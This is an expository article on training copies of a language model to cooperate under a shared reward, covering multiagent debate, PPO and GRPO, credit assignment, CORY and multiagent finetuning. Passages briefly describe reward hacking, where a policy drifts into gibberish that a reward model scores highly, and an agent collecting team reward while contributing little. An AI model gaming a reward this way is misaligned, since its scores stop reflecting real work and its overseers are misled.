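# Training copies of a language model to collaborate for a shared reward

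## Team rewards, copies and shared weights

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its weights, the numbers inside the network, determine how probable each next token is. Developers can run many copies of one model at once and give each its own instructions. For example, one copy can write a program while another tests it. Researchers call such copies agents. Since 2024, several groups have trained agents as a team. They start several agents from the same model, score their joint result, and use that score to adjust every agent's weights. This method is a form of cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, which *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) defines as learning in which all agents share a single, joint reward. Two questions recur in this work: how directly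 the training rewards a copy for helping another, and whether copies of one model develop different roles.

### Debate without training

The starting point was a procedure that doesn't change the model's weights. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) gave several copies of ChatGPT the same question. Each copy first answered independently. The researchers then added the other copies' answers to each copy's prompt, asked for an updated response, and repeated this step. They called the procedure multiagent debate, although they didn't assign the copies opposing positions.

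In one of the paper's examples, the copies had to count the gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy answered 225, and the other correctly answered 595 (175 + 140 + 280). After reading its partner's solution, the first copy changed its answer to 560, which was also wrong, and it reached 595 only after another exchange.

Most of the experiments used three agents and two rounds. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on arithmetic, grade-school mathematics and MMLU (a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge), and the accuracy of short biographies of computer scientists.

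| Method | Arithmetic | Grade-school maths | MMLU | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 67.0 | 77.0 | 63.9 | 66.0 |
| One agent that critiques its own answer | 72.1 | 75.0 | 57.7 | 68.3 |
| Majority vote among several agents | 69.0 | 81.0 | – | – |
| Debate | 81.8 | 85.0 | 71.1 | 73.8 |

Debate clearly improves on a single agent. Its advantage over a plain vote is less clear in grade-school mathematics, where the four-point difference lies within the error margins. Debate also takes more compute than a vote because every copy has to answer more than once. Still, Du and colleagues found cases in which every copy began with a wrong answer and the group ended with the right one, which a vote cannot achieve. They also found the copies rather "agreeable", and prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

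That agreeableness is one reason to train. A developer can prompt a model to weigh a teammate's answer, but a prompt gives the model no practice or feedback. Later tests of untrained teams found related weaknesses. Amato describes a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which agents cannot finish a dish alone. Language models playing it responded to requests for help more reliably than they made them. Amato also cites an analysis by Cemri and colleagues of 1,642 execution records from seven multi-agent frameworks, which found failure rates between 41% and 86.7%. The largest share of those failures came from how people had organised the systems, so better design might fix some of them without training.

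In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence. They built software in which a lead agent hires specialists and exchanges messages with them. Two models they had not trained in this software, Nemotron 3 Super and Inkling Small, each scored lower with it than without it on 12 of 16 benchmarks. The model they had trained in it did better as an organisation than as a single agent on 12 of the 16.

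### From imitation to reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, people supply prompts with good responses, and the model learns to imitate those responses through updates that make their tokens more probable. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) note in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that good demonstrations are hard to obtain in quantity. Reinforcement learning does not need them. The model writes its own responses, and a program, a person or another model scores them. One complete attempt is a rollout, its score is the reward, and the model, as the chooser of actions, is the policy, written π.

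Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning have nearly the same mathematics. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) writes both as a coefficient multiplied by the gradient of a token's log-probability, which is the direction in which the weights must move to make the token more likely. In supervised fine-tuning the coefficient is 1 for every token of the demonstration. In reinforcement learning it depends on the reward and can be negative, which makes the token less likely. In rejection sampling, which falls between the two, the model generates many answers, the researchers discard the wrong ones, and the model learns to imitate the rest. In the *DeepSeekMath* experiments this worked much better when the answers came from the current version of the model than when they all came from the model before training, and the difference emerged late in training.

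The simplest reinforcement learning update, REINFORCE, is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; (R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid o),$$

where θ stands for the weights, o for what the model has read, a for what it wrote, R for the reward and b for a baseline, the score one would expect. The difference R − b is the advantage. An answer that beats expectations becomes more likely, and one that falls short becomes less likely. Subtracting the baseline leaves the average direction of the update unchanged, as long as b does not depend on the action, and it removes a good deal of noise.

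Most of the cases use one of two refinements. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) estimates the baseline with a second network, the value model, and limits how far one round of updates can move the policy. It computes the ratio ρ between a token's probability under the new weights and under the old ones, and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

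with A for the advantage. If ε is 0.2 and the advantage is positive, the incentive to raise a token's probability stops once the token has become 1.2 times as likely as before. The drawback is the value model, which is usually about as large as the policy itself.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, drops the value model. It samples a group of answers to the same question and uses the group as its own yardstick:

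$$A_j=\frac{r_j-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose four answers earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If only one answer were right, it would get about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. In the basic version, every token of an answer gets the same advantage, even those in a useless detour. GRPO saves memory, but it tends to need many more samples per prompt than other methods, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how its reward compares with those of the other answers. The *DeepSeekMath* run sampled 64 answers to each question.

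Both algorithms often include a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from the starting model. In the PPO version, the penalty on each token is β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and under the starting model. With β at 0.04, a token whose probability has risen from 0.05 to 0.5 incurs a penalty of about 0.09. The penalty guards against reward hacking. Without it, according to *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a policy can drift into gibberish that a learned reward model scores highly. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that some recent projects leave the penalty out.

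Updating all the weights of a large model takes a lot of memory, and training a team of separate copies multiplies the amount. Adapters reduce the memory needed. The common form, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains only a pair of thin matrices for each large one, whose product is added to the large matrix as a correction. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 trainable numbers, less than 1% of the matrix's 16.8 million.

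### Several agents, one reward

The standard description of a cooperative team is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It has a set of agents, a set of possible world states, a set of actions for each agent, the probabilities that joint actions lead from one state to another, a set of observations for each agent with their probabilities, and one reward function, shared by the team, that depends on the state and all the agents' actions. No agent sees the full state, and each acts on its own history of observations and actions.

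Recent work on language models fits this framework easily, as Amato describes. An agent's observation is its prompt, its action is the whole response it writes, and the number of turns in the dialogue sets the length of the episode. Finding the best team behaviour is intractable in general. For finite problems with a fixed horizon, it is NEXP-complete, which in practice means that computation time grows doubly exponentially. Researchers therefore use gradients to improve policies step by step.

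The gradient for a team is simple. Given their observations, the agents choose their actions separately, so the probability of the joint action is the product of the individual probabilities. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only one term of that sum contains the weights of agent i. Its update is therefore

$$\Delta\theta_i \;\propto\; R\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_i(a_i\mid o_i),$$

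where R is the team reward and o_i stands for everything agent i has seen. Peshkin and colleagues proved in 2000 that agents which follow these separate gradients together follow the gradient of the team as a whole. Under the usual technical conditions they reach a local optimum, provided that they all learn at the same time from the same episodes. A local optimum can still be a mediocre way of working together that no small change improves.

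The formula also rewards helping, but only through its effect on the final score. If agent 1 writes an explanation that lets agent 2 solve the problem, R goes up, and R multiplies the gradient of the explanation.

That indirectness creates the credit assignment problem, which is working out how much each agent contributed to a joint result. For example, if agent A writes a complete and correct proof and agent B adds "I agree", the team receives a reward of 1. Both agents then receive the same positive advantage, and the update reinforces "I agree" with the same multiplier as the proof. If A makes an error in the next rollout and ignores B's correct objection, the team receives 0, and the update discourages B's good criticism.

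These accidents average out over many rollouts. If nothing B writes affects the score, the average update to B is zero. Learning to contribute is slower, because variation caused by A obscures the effect of B's effort. Suppose the team succeeds 50% of the time when B idles and 60% when B checks the work. That difference would stand out from chance, at the usual two standard errors, only after roughly 200 rollouts of each kind. Until then, B can keep collecting the team reward while adding little. The problem gets worse with more agents and longer episodes. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) argues, informally and without a proof, that a final reward spread evenly over a growing number of decisions becomes hard to distinguish from noise in the baseline. Counterfactual methods address this by estimating what the team would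 have scored had one agent acted differently.

Researchers disagree about how much the credit-assignment problem matters in practice. The Kimi team, which trained a coordinator of many helper agents for its K2.5 model, froze the helpers and trained only the coordinator, citing ambiguous credit and instability. Zarov and colleagues instead trained every agent, in organisations of up to nine with episodes of more than five hours, and gave all their tokens the same collective advantage. Average performance on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% after supervised fine-tuning to 51.8% after 200 steps. They also point to earlier work outside language models, in which PPO agents with only a team reward matched methods built for credit assignment. So a shared signal can be enough to learn from, at least with large batches, but these results don't show how much faster agents would learn from a more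 precise one.

### Three meanings of "copy"

Papers use the word "copy" for different arrangements. In one, researchers clone the starting weights and then update each clone on its own outputs. The clones are identical until the first update, then become separate policies that can each adapt to the behavior of their particular partner. This requires a full set of weights for every agent.

Adapters take less memory than a separate full model for each role. All agents run on one frozen base model, and each role, such as programmer or tester, has its own adapter. The agents therefore share nearly all their weights, and training for a role changes only its adapter, a small file that the system loads on that role's turn.

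The last arrangement keeps one set of weights for every role throughout training, a shared policy. Researchers in cooperative reinforcement learning know it as parameter sharing and have long used it. The contributions of the agents simply add up:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; R\sum_i \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid o_i).$$

Avalon-M1 and the self-play method in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) both work this way. In the self-play method, one model plays every member of the team. Agents that share a policy can still behave differently because each reads a different prompt and accumulates a different history. Zarov and colleagues call this context-level specialisation, as opposed to specialisation in the weights.

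Whether the copies share weights changes what it means to reward one for helping another. With separate weights, the helper and the agent it helps are two policies, and updating one doesn't change the other. A shared policy uses the same weights for every role, so whatever one role learns is available to the others, including bad lessons. For example, an update that reinforces B's "I agree" also changes the weights A uses to write proofs.

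CORY appeared in 2024 and trained a pair of copies on the sum of their rewards. In 2025, Multiagent finetuning trained copies on the answers they had settled on in debate, MAPoRL rewarded answers for their effect on later ones, and MAGRPO and AT-GRPO adapted GRPO to teams. Dr. MAS followed in early 2026 and addressed the instability of GRPO in such teams.

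## CORY: pioneer and observer copies with a summed reward

CORY, the earliest of these methods, trains two copies of a model together so that either can later work alone. Ma, Hu and colleagues introduced it in *Coevolving with the Other You* (2024) to make reinforcement learning more stable. A model such as Llama-2 picks from 32,000 tokens at every step but receives a reward only after the response is complete. In this setting, PPO can train a model to produce repetitive, heavily biased text that still scores well, even with a KL penalty. Ma and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and CORY tries to prevent it by training the model with a second copy while keeping the KL penalty.

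### How the two copies train

Training starts by duplicating the model. One copy, the pioneer, reads a query s and writes an answer a₁. The other copy, the observer, reads both the query and the pioneer's answer and then writes its own answer, a₂. A reward function r scores the two answers separately, and each copy receives the sum:

$$R = r(s,a_1)+r(s,a_2).$$

In the mathematics experiment, the pioneer's prompt contained one solved example followed by the question. The observer's prompt also included the pioneer's answer, labelled as a reference. One question concerned a pancake breakfast that sold 60 stacks of pancakes at $4 and 90 slices of bacon at $2. An answer earned 1 if its final number was 420 and 0 otherwise, which allows four outcomes:

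| Pioneer's answer | Observer's answer | r(s, a₁) | r(s, a₂) | Reward to each copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 420 | 420 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 410 | 420 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 420 | 410 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 410 | 410 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The observer receives 1 both when it corrects the pioneer's mistake and when it spoils a correct answer.

The copies have separate weights, θ₁ and θ₂, and PPO updates each copy on its own answers. Each copy also has its own KL penalty, which compares it with the starting model on the same prompt. For the observer, that prompt includes the pioneer's answer.

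The copies exchange roles every five iterations, so each spends 50 iterations in each role over a run of 100. A copy that always worked as the observer could come to depend on having an answer to read, which it would not have when working alone. Ma and colleagues call this dependence prompt bias.

### Who earns a reward for helping

Ma and colleagues describe the sum as rewarding each copy for the other's improvement. Each copy does receive the other's score, but within a rollout the formula gives only one copy an incentive to help the other. This argument follows from applying the basic REINFORCE update to the published reward, leaving aside the KL penalty, and does not appear in the paper.

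Take the pioneer first. Let q(a₁) be the observer's expected score after reading a₁. Averaged over the observer's possible answers, the pioneer's update is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta_{\text{pio}}]\;\propto\;\mathbb{E}\big[(r(s,a_1)+q(a_1))\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{pio}}(a_1\mid s)\big].$$

The term q(a₁) rewards the pioneer for helping the observer. Suppose the pioneer can give two wrong answers to the pancake question. In the first, it works out 240 and 180 correctly but adds them incorrectly, and the observer then finds 420 in 70% of cases. In the second, it gives only a wrong number, and the observer succeeds in 20%. A model training alone would earn 0 for either answer. Under CORY, the first earns 0.7 on average and the second 0.2, so training favours the first.

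The summed reward can favor a less accurate style of answer from the pioneer if it helps the observer enough. A style that is right 50% of the time and leads the observer to the right answer 60% of the time has an expected summed reward of 1.1. A style that is right only 45% of the time but leads the observer to the right answer 75% of the time has an expected summed reward of 1.2.

The observer's position is different, because the pioneer's score is already fixed when the observer starts to write. Like the baseline in REINFORCE, that score drops out of the observer's average update:

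$$\mathbb{E}_{a_2}\big[r(s,a_1)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{obs}}(a_2\mid s,a_1)\big]=r(s,a_1)\,\nabla\sum_{a_2}\pi_{\text{obs}}(a_2\mid s,a_1)=r(s,a_1)\,\nabla 1=0.$$

The observer's reward includes an extra point whenever the pioneer is right, but the observer's own answer can't affect that point. The point therefore adds equally to the reward for every answer the observer could give. The probabilities of those answers always add up to 1, so no update can raise them all together. On average, only the observer's own score affects its training.

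The pioneer's score can still add noise to individual updates. The observer's value model can remove some of this noise because it also receives the pioneer's answer and can learn to predict whether that answer is right. The result is exact for REINFORCE and approximate for PPO, which clips its updates and uses each batch several times.

The paper's pseudocode differs from the formula in one place, where it computes the observer's own score from a₁ instead of a₂. This is probably a misprint. If the observer trained on that score, its answer would have no effect on either copy's task reward.

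Exchanging roles gives each copy a turn at being rewarded for helping the other. But the reward for helping depends only on the partner's next answer. If a pioneer's answer taught the observer something that improved its work 20 iterations later, the pioneer would get no extra reward for it.

### Film reviews and school mathematics

The first experiment used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and a collection of IMDB film reviews. The model received the first two to eight tokens of a review and had to continue it in a positive tone. A classifier trained on the same collection scored the sentiment. PPO and CORY each ran for 100 iterations of 256 prompts each, and Ma and colleagues averaged the curves over three random seeds.

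PPO and CORY reached similar sentiment scores, but by the end of training the PPO model's KL divergence from the starting model was more than twice that of the CORY copies. The difference is visible in the text. Given the opening "I find it hard to believe", the PPO model continued with "amazing marvelous marvelous marvelous spectacular terrific" and more of the same. A CORY copy wrote "that we've all had wonderful amazing", which is ungrammatical but closer to a sentence.

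Ma and colleagues also tracked a combined reward, the task score minus the KL penalty, which rose for CORY and fell for PPO. Since PPO trains a single model to raise this reward, the fall suggests that the baseline was working badly, and better settings might have narrowed the gap.

The second experiment used GSM8K, a set of about 8,800 grade-school mathematics problems, and Llama-2-7b-chat, compressed to 4 bits per weight to save memory. PPO's task reward peaked after about 50 iterations and then declined, while its KL divergence showed no sign of settling. CORY's reward was steadier and higher, and its KL divergence was considerably lower. The CORY model solved 18% of the test problems with a single attempt at each (pass@1).

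That score is very low by current standards. In *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a newer and much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on GSM8K. It scored 61.6% before training and 82.4% after ordinary GRPO. Because CORY's result comes from a model that did poorly on these problems, it can't show whether a partner would help a model that already solves most of them.

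The main GSM8K comparison used a learning rate of 0.0001 for CORY and 0.00001 for PPO. The learning rate sets the size of each update, and Ma and colleagues had searched for the settings that made PPO most stable. They also ran both methods at both rates, on the 7-billion-parameter model and on a 13-billion-parameter version:

| Model | Learning rate | PPO | CORY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.0001 | Collapsed | Stable, with low KL divergence |
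| 7B | 0.00001 | Fairly good reward, but KL divergence rose ever faster | Stable, with low KL divergence |
| 13B | 0.0001 | Collapsed quickly | Good reward and low KL divergence |
| 13B | 0.00001 | Reward rose steadily, but KL divergence rose ever faster | Stable, but the reward did not improve |

CORY was stable across a wider range of settings, which is useful when every training run is expensive. But stability alone is not enough. In the run in the last row, PPO learned the task, while CORY's KL divergence settled without any gain in reward.

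A further test on the 7B model varied the strength of the KL penalty across four values, from 0.00001 to 0.01. CORY consistently achieved a better trade-off between task reward and KL divergence than PPO. This is stronger evidence than a comparison at a single setting, because a method can always lower its KL divergence by giving up some reward.

REINFORCE, another baseline, collapsed more readily than PPO. Elastic Reset, a baseline that periodically resets the model during training, recovered some of the lost performance, but its results fluctuated so much that it was hard to know when to stop training.

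### What the partner and the role exchange contribute

Ma and colleagues used the film-review task to find out which parts of CORY mattered. Two copies have twice as many trainable weights as one, so the researchers first trained GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, with PPO alone. Its task reward rose quickly to the maximum, but its KL divergence kept growing until the model collapsed. So extra parameters alone don't explain CORY's stability.

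The test also doesn't control for the number of answers generated. CORY produces two answers to each query, so it generates twice as many as PPO over the same number of iterations. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the method doubles the computing resources required. A fairer baseline would let the single model generate twice as many answers, as Zhang and colleagues did when they tested HACPO, their method for training several models together.

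In the next test, the copies still exchanged roles and shared the summed reward, but the observer could no longer see the pioneer's answer. The task rewards became unstable, and the KL divergences were higher than in full CORY. The derivation above predicts this instability, because if neither copy can affect the other's answer, the partner's score adds noise to each copy's updates without changing their average. Ma and colleagues likewise compare this version to PPO with a noisier reward.

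However, hiding the answer removes two things at once: the observer's chance to learn from an example and the pioneer's incentive to write a useful one. To separate them, the observer would have to keep reading the answer while each copy received only its own score. Ma and colleagues came close to this experiment. They changed the reward to

$$R_{\text{self}}+\lambda R_{\text{other}}$$

and tried values of −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5 for λ, but not 0. Negative values led to significantly lower task rewards than positive ones. That is what one would expect if the pioneer responds to the partner term, because a negative λ pays it to mislead the observer. But without a run at 0, the experiment can't show whether the summed reward works any better than letting each copy keep its own score.

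In the third test, the observer still saw the pioneer's answer, but the two copies did not exchange roles. Both earned good task rewards, but their KL divergences were much higher than in full CORY. The observer's KL divergence was significantly lower than the pioneer's.

The KL penalty helps explain the observer's advantage because it compares the observer with a starting model that has read the same answer from the pioneer. If that answer is already a cheerful review, the starting model is likely to write something cheerful too, so the observer can score well with only small changes to its probabilities. The pioneer has no such example and must change its probabilities more. Ma and colleagues give the related explanation that the pioneer's answer makes the task easier for the observer, which leaves more room to reduce the KL divergence.

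The copies then exchange roles, so the one that learned with this help becomes the pioneer. Ma and colleagues suggest that the exchange encourages a model to represent a query in much the same way whether or not an answer accompanies it. They support this idea with training curves but did not examine the models' internal representations.

The exchange is also meant to prevent a permanent division of labour by pushing both copies towards the same abilities. On the film reviews, the curves of the copy that started as pioneer and the copy that started as observer nearly coincided. After training, either copy could do the task alone. The similar scores suggest that the copies developed similar abilities, but don't prove that they behave identically. Showing that would require a more direct measure of specialization.

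### Later tests and successors

Lin, Cao and colleagues (2025) later tested CORY with stronger models in *Interactive Learning for LLM Reasoning*, as a baseline for their own method, ILR. They trained on 11,000 problems from the MATH collection, then tested each model alone on five sets of mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy in percent over five random seeds. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that limits updates for a whole response instead of token by token. CORY and ILR have two figures per model because Lin and colleagues trained each model with two different partners.

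| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.99 | 50.76 | 54.70 |
| PPO alone | 37.58 | 52.32 | 56.43 |
| GRPO alone | 37.70 | 52.29 | 56.17 |
| GSPO alone | 38.18 | 52.64 | 56.71 |
| CORY | 38.93 and 38.95 | 53.53 and 53.20 | 57.15 and 57.48 |
| ILR | 40.88 and 40.44 | 54.08 and 54.31 | 58.00 and 58.20 |

CORY beat PPO by 0.7 to 1.4 points in all six pairings, and GSPO by only 0.4 to 0.9 points. These gains are small given the uncertainty. For Llama, the 95% confidence interval around the PPO average was ±0.93 points. The consistency across pairings is mildly encouraging, but the partners were different models, such as a Llama and a Qwen, and a different model can contribute knowledge that a copy lacks. The results are therefore better evidence for learning with a partner than for learning with a copy of the same model.

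Like CORY, ILR and HACPO aim to train models together and use them separately, but neither uses the summed reward. In ILR, each model proposes a solution, analyses its partner's and writes a revised answer. Its reward is the revised answer's score plus a limited adjustment for how that score compares with the partner's average. In HACPO, each model answers without seeing the others' answers and is then trained on its own scored answers and those of its partners.

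## Multiagent finetuning: copies trained on the answers their debate agreed on

Unlike CORY, multiagent finetuning doesn't need a reward function that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) had copies of a model debate a question, took a majority vote, and fine-tuned each copy on its own responses that agreed with the result. They wanted the model to keep improving for longer. When one model trains repeatedly on its own output, its answers become more alike and it soon stops improving. Several copies with separate training data might stay different enough to keep learning.

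### Six copies and six training sets

The method starts with N generators and N critics, all copied from one model (N is 3 in the main experiments). The generators answer the question independently. In the next round, a critic takes over from each generator, reads a summary of the other agents' answers, and writes an updated answer. The majority answer in the last round, ŷ, becomes the label for that question, whether or not it is correct.

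Each copy then gets its own training set. Generator n keeps its first answer if that answer matches ŷ. Critic n keeps the whole sequence of answers from its position in the debate if the last one matches ŷ. These sequences fall into two groups: "corrected", where the first answer differed from ŷ, and "maintained", where it already matched. A weight w sets the mix:

$$D_n^{C}=w\,D_n^{\text{corrected}}+(1-w)\,D_n^{\text{maintained}}.$$

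Without such a weight, if a model got most questions right the first time, its critics would train mostly on answers that stayed correct and on few examples of fixing a mistake.

Take the problem 12 + 5 × 7 + 9 − 4 × 6, which has the form of the paper's arithmetic questions and equals 32. Suppose generator 2 adds 12 and 5 before multiplying and gets 104. Critic 2 then corrects the error, while critic 3 wrongly adopts it:

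| Position | First answer | Last answer | Generator trains on | Critic trains on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 32 | Its first answer | A maintained answer |
| 2 | 104 | 32 | Nothing | A corrected answer |
| 3 | 32 | 104 | Its first answer | Nothing |

The majority answer is 32, and the training sets are sound. But if critic 2 had stayed with 104, 104 would have won two votes to one. Generator 2 would then train on its mistake, the two correct first answers would be left out of the training data, and critic 3's change from 32 to 104 would count as a correction.

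Fine-tuning is ordinary imitation of the selected responses. For the open models, Subramaniam and colleagues used 500 questions to update all the weights of every copy. The updated copies can then debate again and produce new training sets for another round.

### What agreement selects for

This procedure resembles rejection sampling, with a vote among the copies instead of an answer key. A response that agrees with the group gets a coefficient of 1 in the update, and every other response gets 0. The procedure doesn't maximise a reward, and its training signal is joint only in the loose sense that the copies' collective answer determines what each of them imitates.

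Multiagent finetuning is therefore a poor way to reward help. In the pancake example from the previous section, CORY could reward a pioneer whose wrong answer contained useful working. Here, a generator with the same answer adds nothing to its own training set, even if its working leads every critic to 420. A generator that persuades the others to accept its answer trains on that answer even if it is wrong.

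Because the copies start from the same model, they are likely to make some of the same mistakes, and training on the answers they agree on may reinforce those mistakes. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2025) gives an example from its own version of debate training. A car uses 4 gallons to travel 100 miles and has a 12-gallon tank. One copy correctly calculated a range of 300 miles, but the other two settled on 48 and outvoted it.

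In one run in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a single small Qwen model trained on the majority vote among its own answers to competition problems. Nearly all the majority answers were wrong, and the model's answers became almost unanimous while its accuracy fell to zero. Wrong majority answers become much more common as problems get harder, according to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

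Wrong votes do not always cause this much damage. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Dylan P., 2026) compared updates based on majority votes with updates based on correct answers in five models and found that they pointed in almost the same direction. The errors differed from question to question and largely cancelled out. Randomly flipping up to 30% of the correct labels preserved the direction of the update, but flipping the same share by a common rule destroyed it. Training on correct answers still produced better results in the end.

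This may explain why multiagent finetuning raised Mistral 7B's accuracy even though most of the votes it trained on were probably wrong. Before finetuning, debate between copies of the model solved only 18% of the test problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and the votes on the training problems came from the same kind of debate.

### Results after one round and after five

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with standard errors. The multiagent finetuning results are from a single round of training. STaR fine-tunes a single model over several rounds on its own solutions, selected using the correct answers. Majority FT fine-tunes a single model on answers that won a vote without a debate, then takes a vote among the model's new answers. The MATH problems come from the three easiest of the collection's five levels.

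| Model and test | One untrained copy | Untrained debate | STaR | Majority FT | Multiagent finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.6 ± 1.4 | 83.3 ± 1.2 | 83.6 ± 1.2 | 83.7 ± 1.2 | 85.6 ± 1.1 |
| GPT-3.5, MATH | 46.8 ± 2.3 | 55.7 ± 2.2 | 53.0 ± 2.2 | 53.4 ± 2.2 | 60.6 ± 2.2 |
| Phi-3 4B, GSM8K | 81.2 ± 1.7 | 84.4 ± 1.6 | 85.8 ± 1.2 | 82.2 ± 1.7 | 88.6 ± 1.4 |
| Phi-3 4B, MATH | 45.6 ± 2.1 | 53.4 ± 2.3 | 51.8 ± 2.1 | 48.6 ± 2.2 | 58.8 ± 2.2 |
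| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 35.6 ± 1.9 | 52.6 ± 1.3 | 45.5 ± 1.5 | 44.6 ± 1.7 | 58.4 ± 2.1 |
| Mistral 7B, MATH | 16.6 ± 1.2 | 18.2 ± 1.4 | 17.8 ± 1.2 | 18.9 ± 1.4 | 22.5 ± 1.9 |
| LLaMA-3 8B, GSM8K | 75.0 ± 1.9 | 78.4 ± 1.4 | – | 77.2 ± 1.9 | 88.6 ± 1.8 |
| LLaMA-3 8B, MATH | 46.8 ± 2.2 | 51.6 ± 2.2 | – | 52.2 ± 2.2 | 57.4 ± 2.2 |

Untrained debate is the fairest comparison because it also uses three agents and two rounds. Training raised its MATH scores by 4.3 to 5.8 points. All four of these gains are positive, but none is twice the standard error of the difference if the scores are treated as independent. The 10-point gain for LLaMA-3 on GSM8K is clear. On simple arithmetic, the gains were 1.4 to 3.6 points.

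The standard error of 2.2 points for Phi-3 on MATH is what a test of 500 problems would produce by itself, so it does not include how much the result might change if the researchers repeated the training. But every method answered the same problems, so a problem-by-problem comparison could detect smaller differences than the separate standard errors suggest.

To test whether separate copies mattered, Subramaniam and colleagues fine-tuned one model on debate results and used it in every position of a new debate. After one round, this single-agent finetuning scored 56.8 ± 2.2 with Phi-3 on MATH, against 58.8 ± 2.2 for the six separate copies, a gap of about one standard error. On MATH, the gap was 3.3 points for Mistral, 3.8 for GPT-3.5 and 5.0 for LLaMA-3. Separate copies scored higher in all 12 combinations of model and task, which is better evidence than any individual gap. Removing the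 critics and fine-tuning only the generators lowered scores by anywhere from 2.2 points on MATH with Phi-3 to 9.8 with GPT-3.5.

The stronger evidence for separate copies comes from repeated training. Over five rounds of multiagent finetuning on MATH, Phi-3's accuracy rose from 58.8% after the first round to 66.0%, and Mistral's rose from 22.5% to 28.2%. With single-agent finetuning, accuracy stopped improving after one round and then declined. Subramaniam and colleagues attribute the decline to the model settling on a narrow range of responses.

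The comparison still changes several things at once. The six copies have six times as many trainable weights as the single model, and they split answering and revising between different copies. One generator and one critic, each used three times, might have done nearly as well. Keeping several copies also takes a lot of GPU memory, between 120 and 240 gigabytes in the open-model experiments.

### Did the copies become different?

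Subramaniam and colleagues measured diversity mainly in two ways. One takes a response y from critic i and asks how likely critic j would have been to write it:

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_j(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Here x is the critic's input, and a higher value means that critic j assigns the response a lower probability. The value rose over the rounds of multiagent finetuning and was higher than under single-agent finetuning. Subramaniam and colleagues interpret rising accuracy combined with falling likelihood as a sign of specialization. But a critic that has developed its own phrasing will assign a low probability to a partner's text even if both solve the problem the same way.

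The other measure, embedding dissimilarity, uses the language model T5-3B to convert each final response into a vector. The dissimilarity of two responses is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors. The measure includes only responses whose answer matches the majority vote, so it compares different ways of writing up the same answer. Dissimilarity stayed roughly level under multiagent finetuning but fell sharply under single-agent finetuning. A simpler check, the share of agents whose final answer differed from the majority's, showed the same pattern.

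For both Phi-3 and Mistral, rounds with higher embedding dissimilarity also tended to have higher accuracy. This correlation doesn't show that diversity caused the improvement. There are only a few rounds per model, and each round changes the weights, the training data and the accuracy together, so anything that changes steadily during training would correlate with accuracy. Subramaniam and colleagues also tried adding variety directly by raising the single fine-tuned model's sampling temperature to 2, which makes unlikely tokens more common, but this did worse than multiagent finetuning. Variety from random sampling is evidently not enough, although a more useful kind of variety could still have caused the gains.

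In another test, the prompts for LLaMA-3 agents included a label such as "GEN1" or "CRIT1" and a short description of the role. These agents scored 50.8% on MATH, close to the 51.6% of ordinary debate and well below the 57.4% of multiagent finetuning, so describing the roles in the prompt did not produce the same benefit. The paper leaves unclear whether the labelled model was fine-tuned, so this result doesn't show whether one set of weights could learn all the roles.

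The paper also offers a simple mathematical model of how specialization might arise. A copy has a skill score for each of three topics, and the scores add up to 1. In each round, the copy trains on the questions it answered correctly, which multiplies each score S by 1 + S. The scores are then rescaled to add up to 1 again. If a copy happens to start with scores of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, they become about 0.342, 0.329 and 0.329 after one round. The lead in the first topic keeps growing until the copy specializes in it.

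This explains how one copy can become lopsided, but nothing in the model steers different copies towards different topics. If three copies each drift towards one of three topics at random, they cover all three only 22% of the time. The rescaling also assumes that progress in one topic causes losses in the others.

### Using the losing answers, or the correct ones

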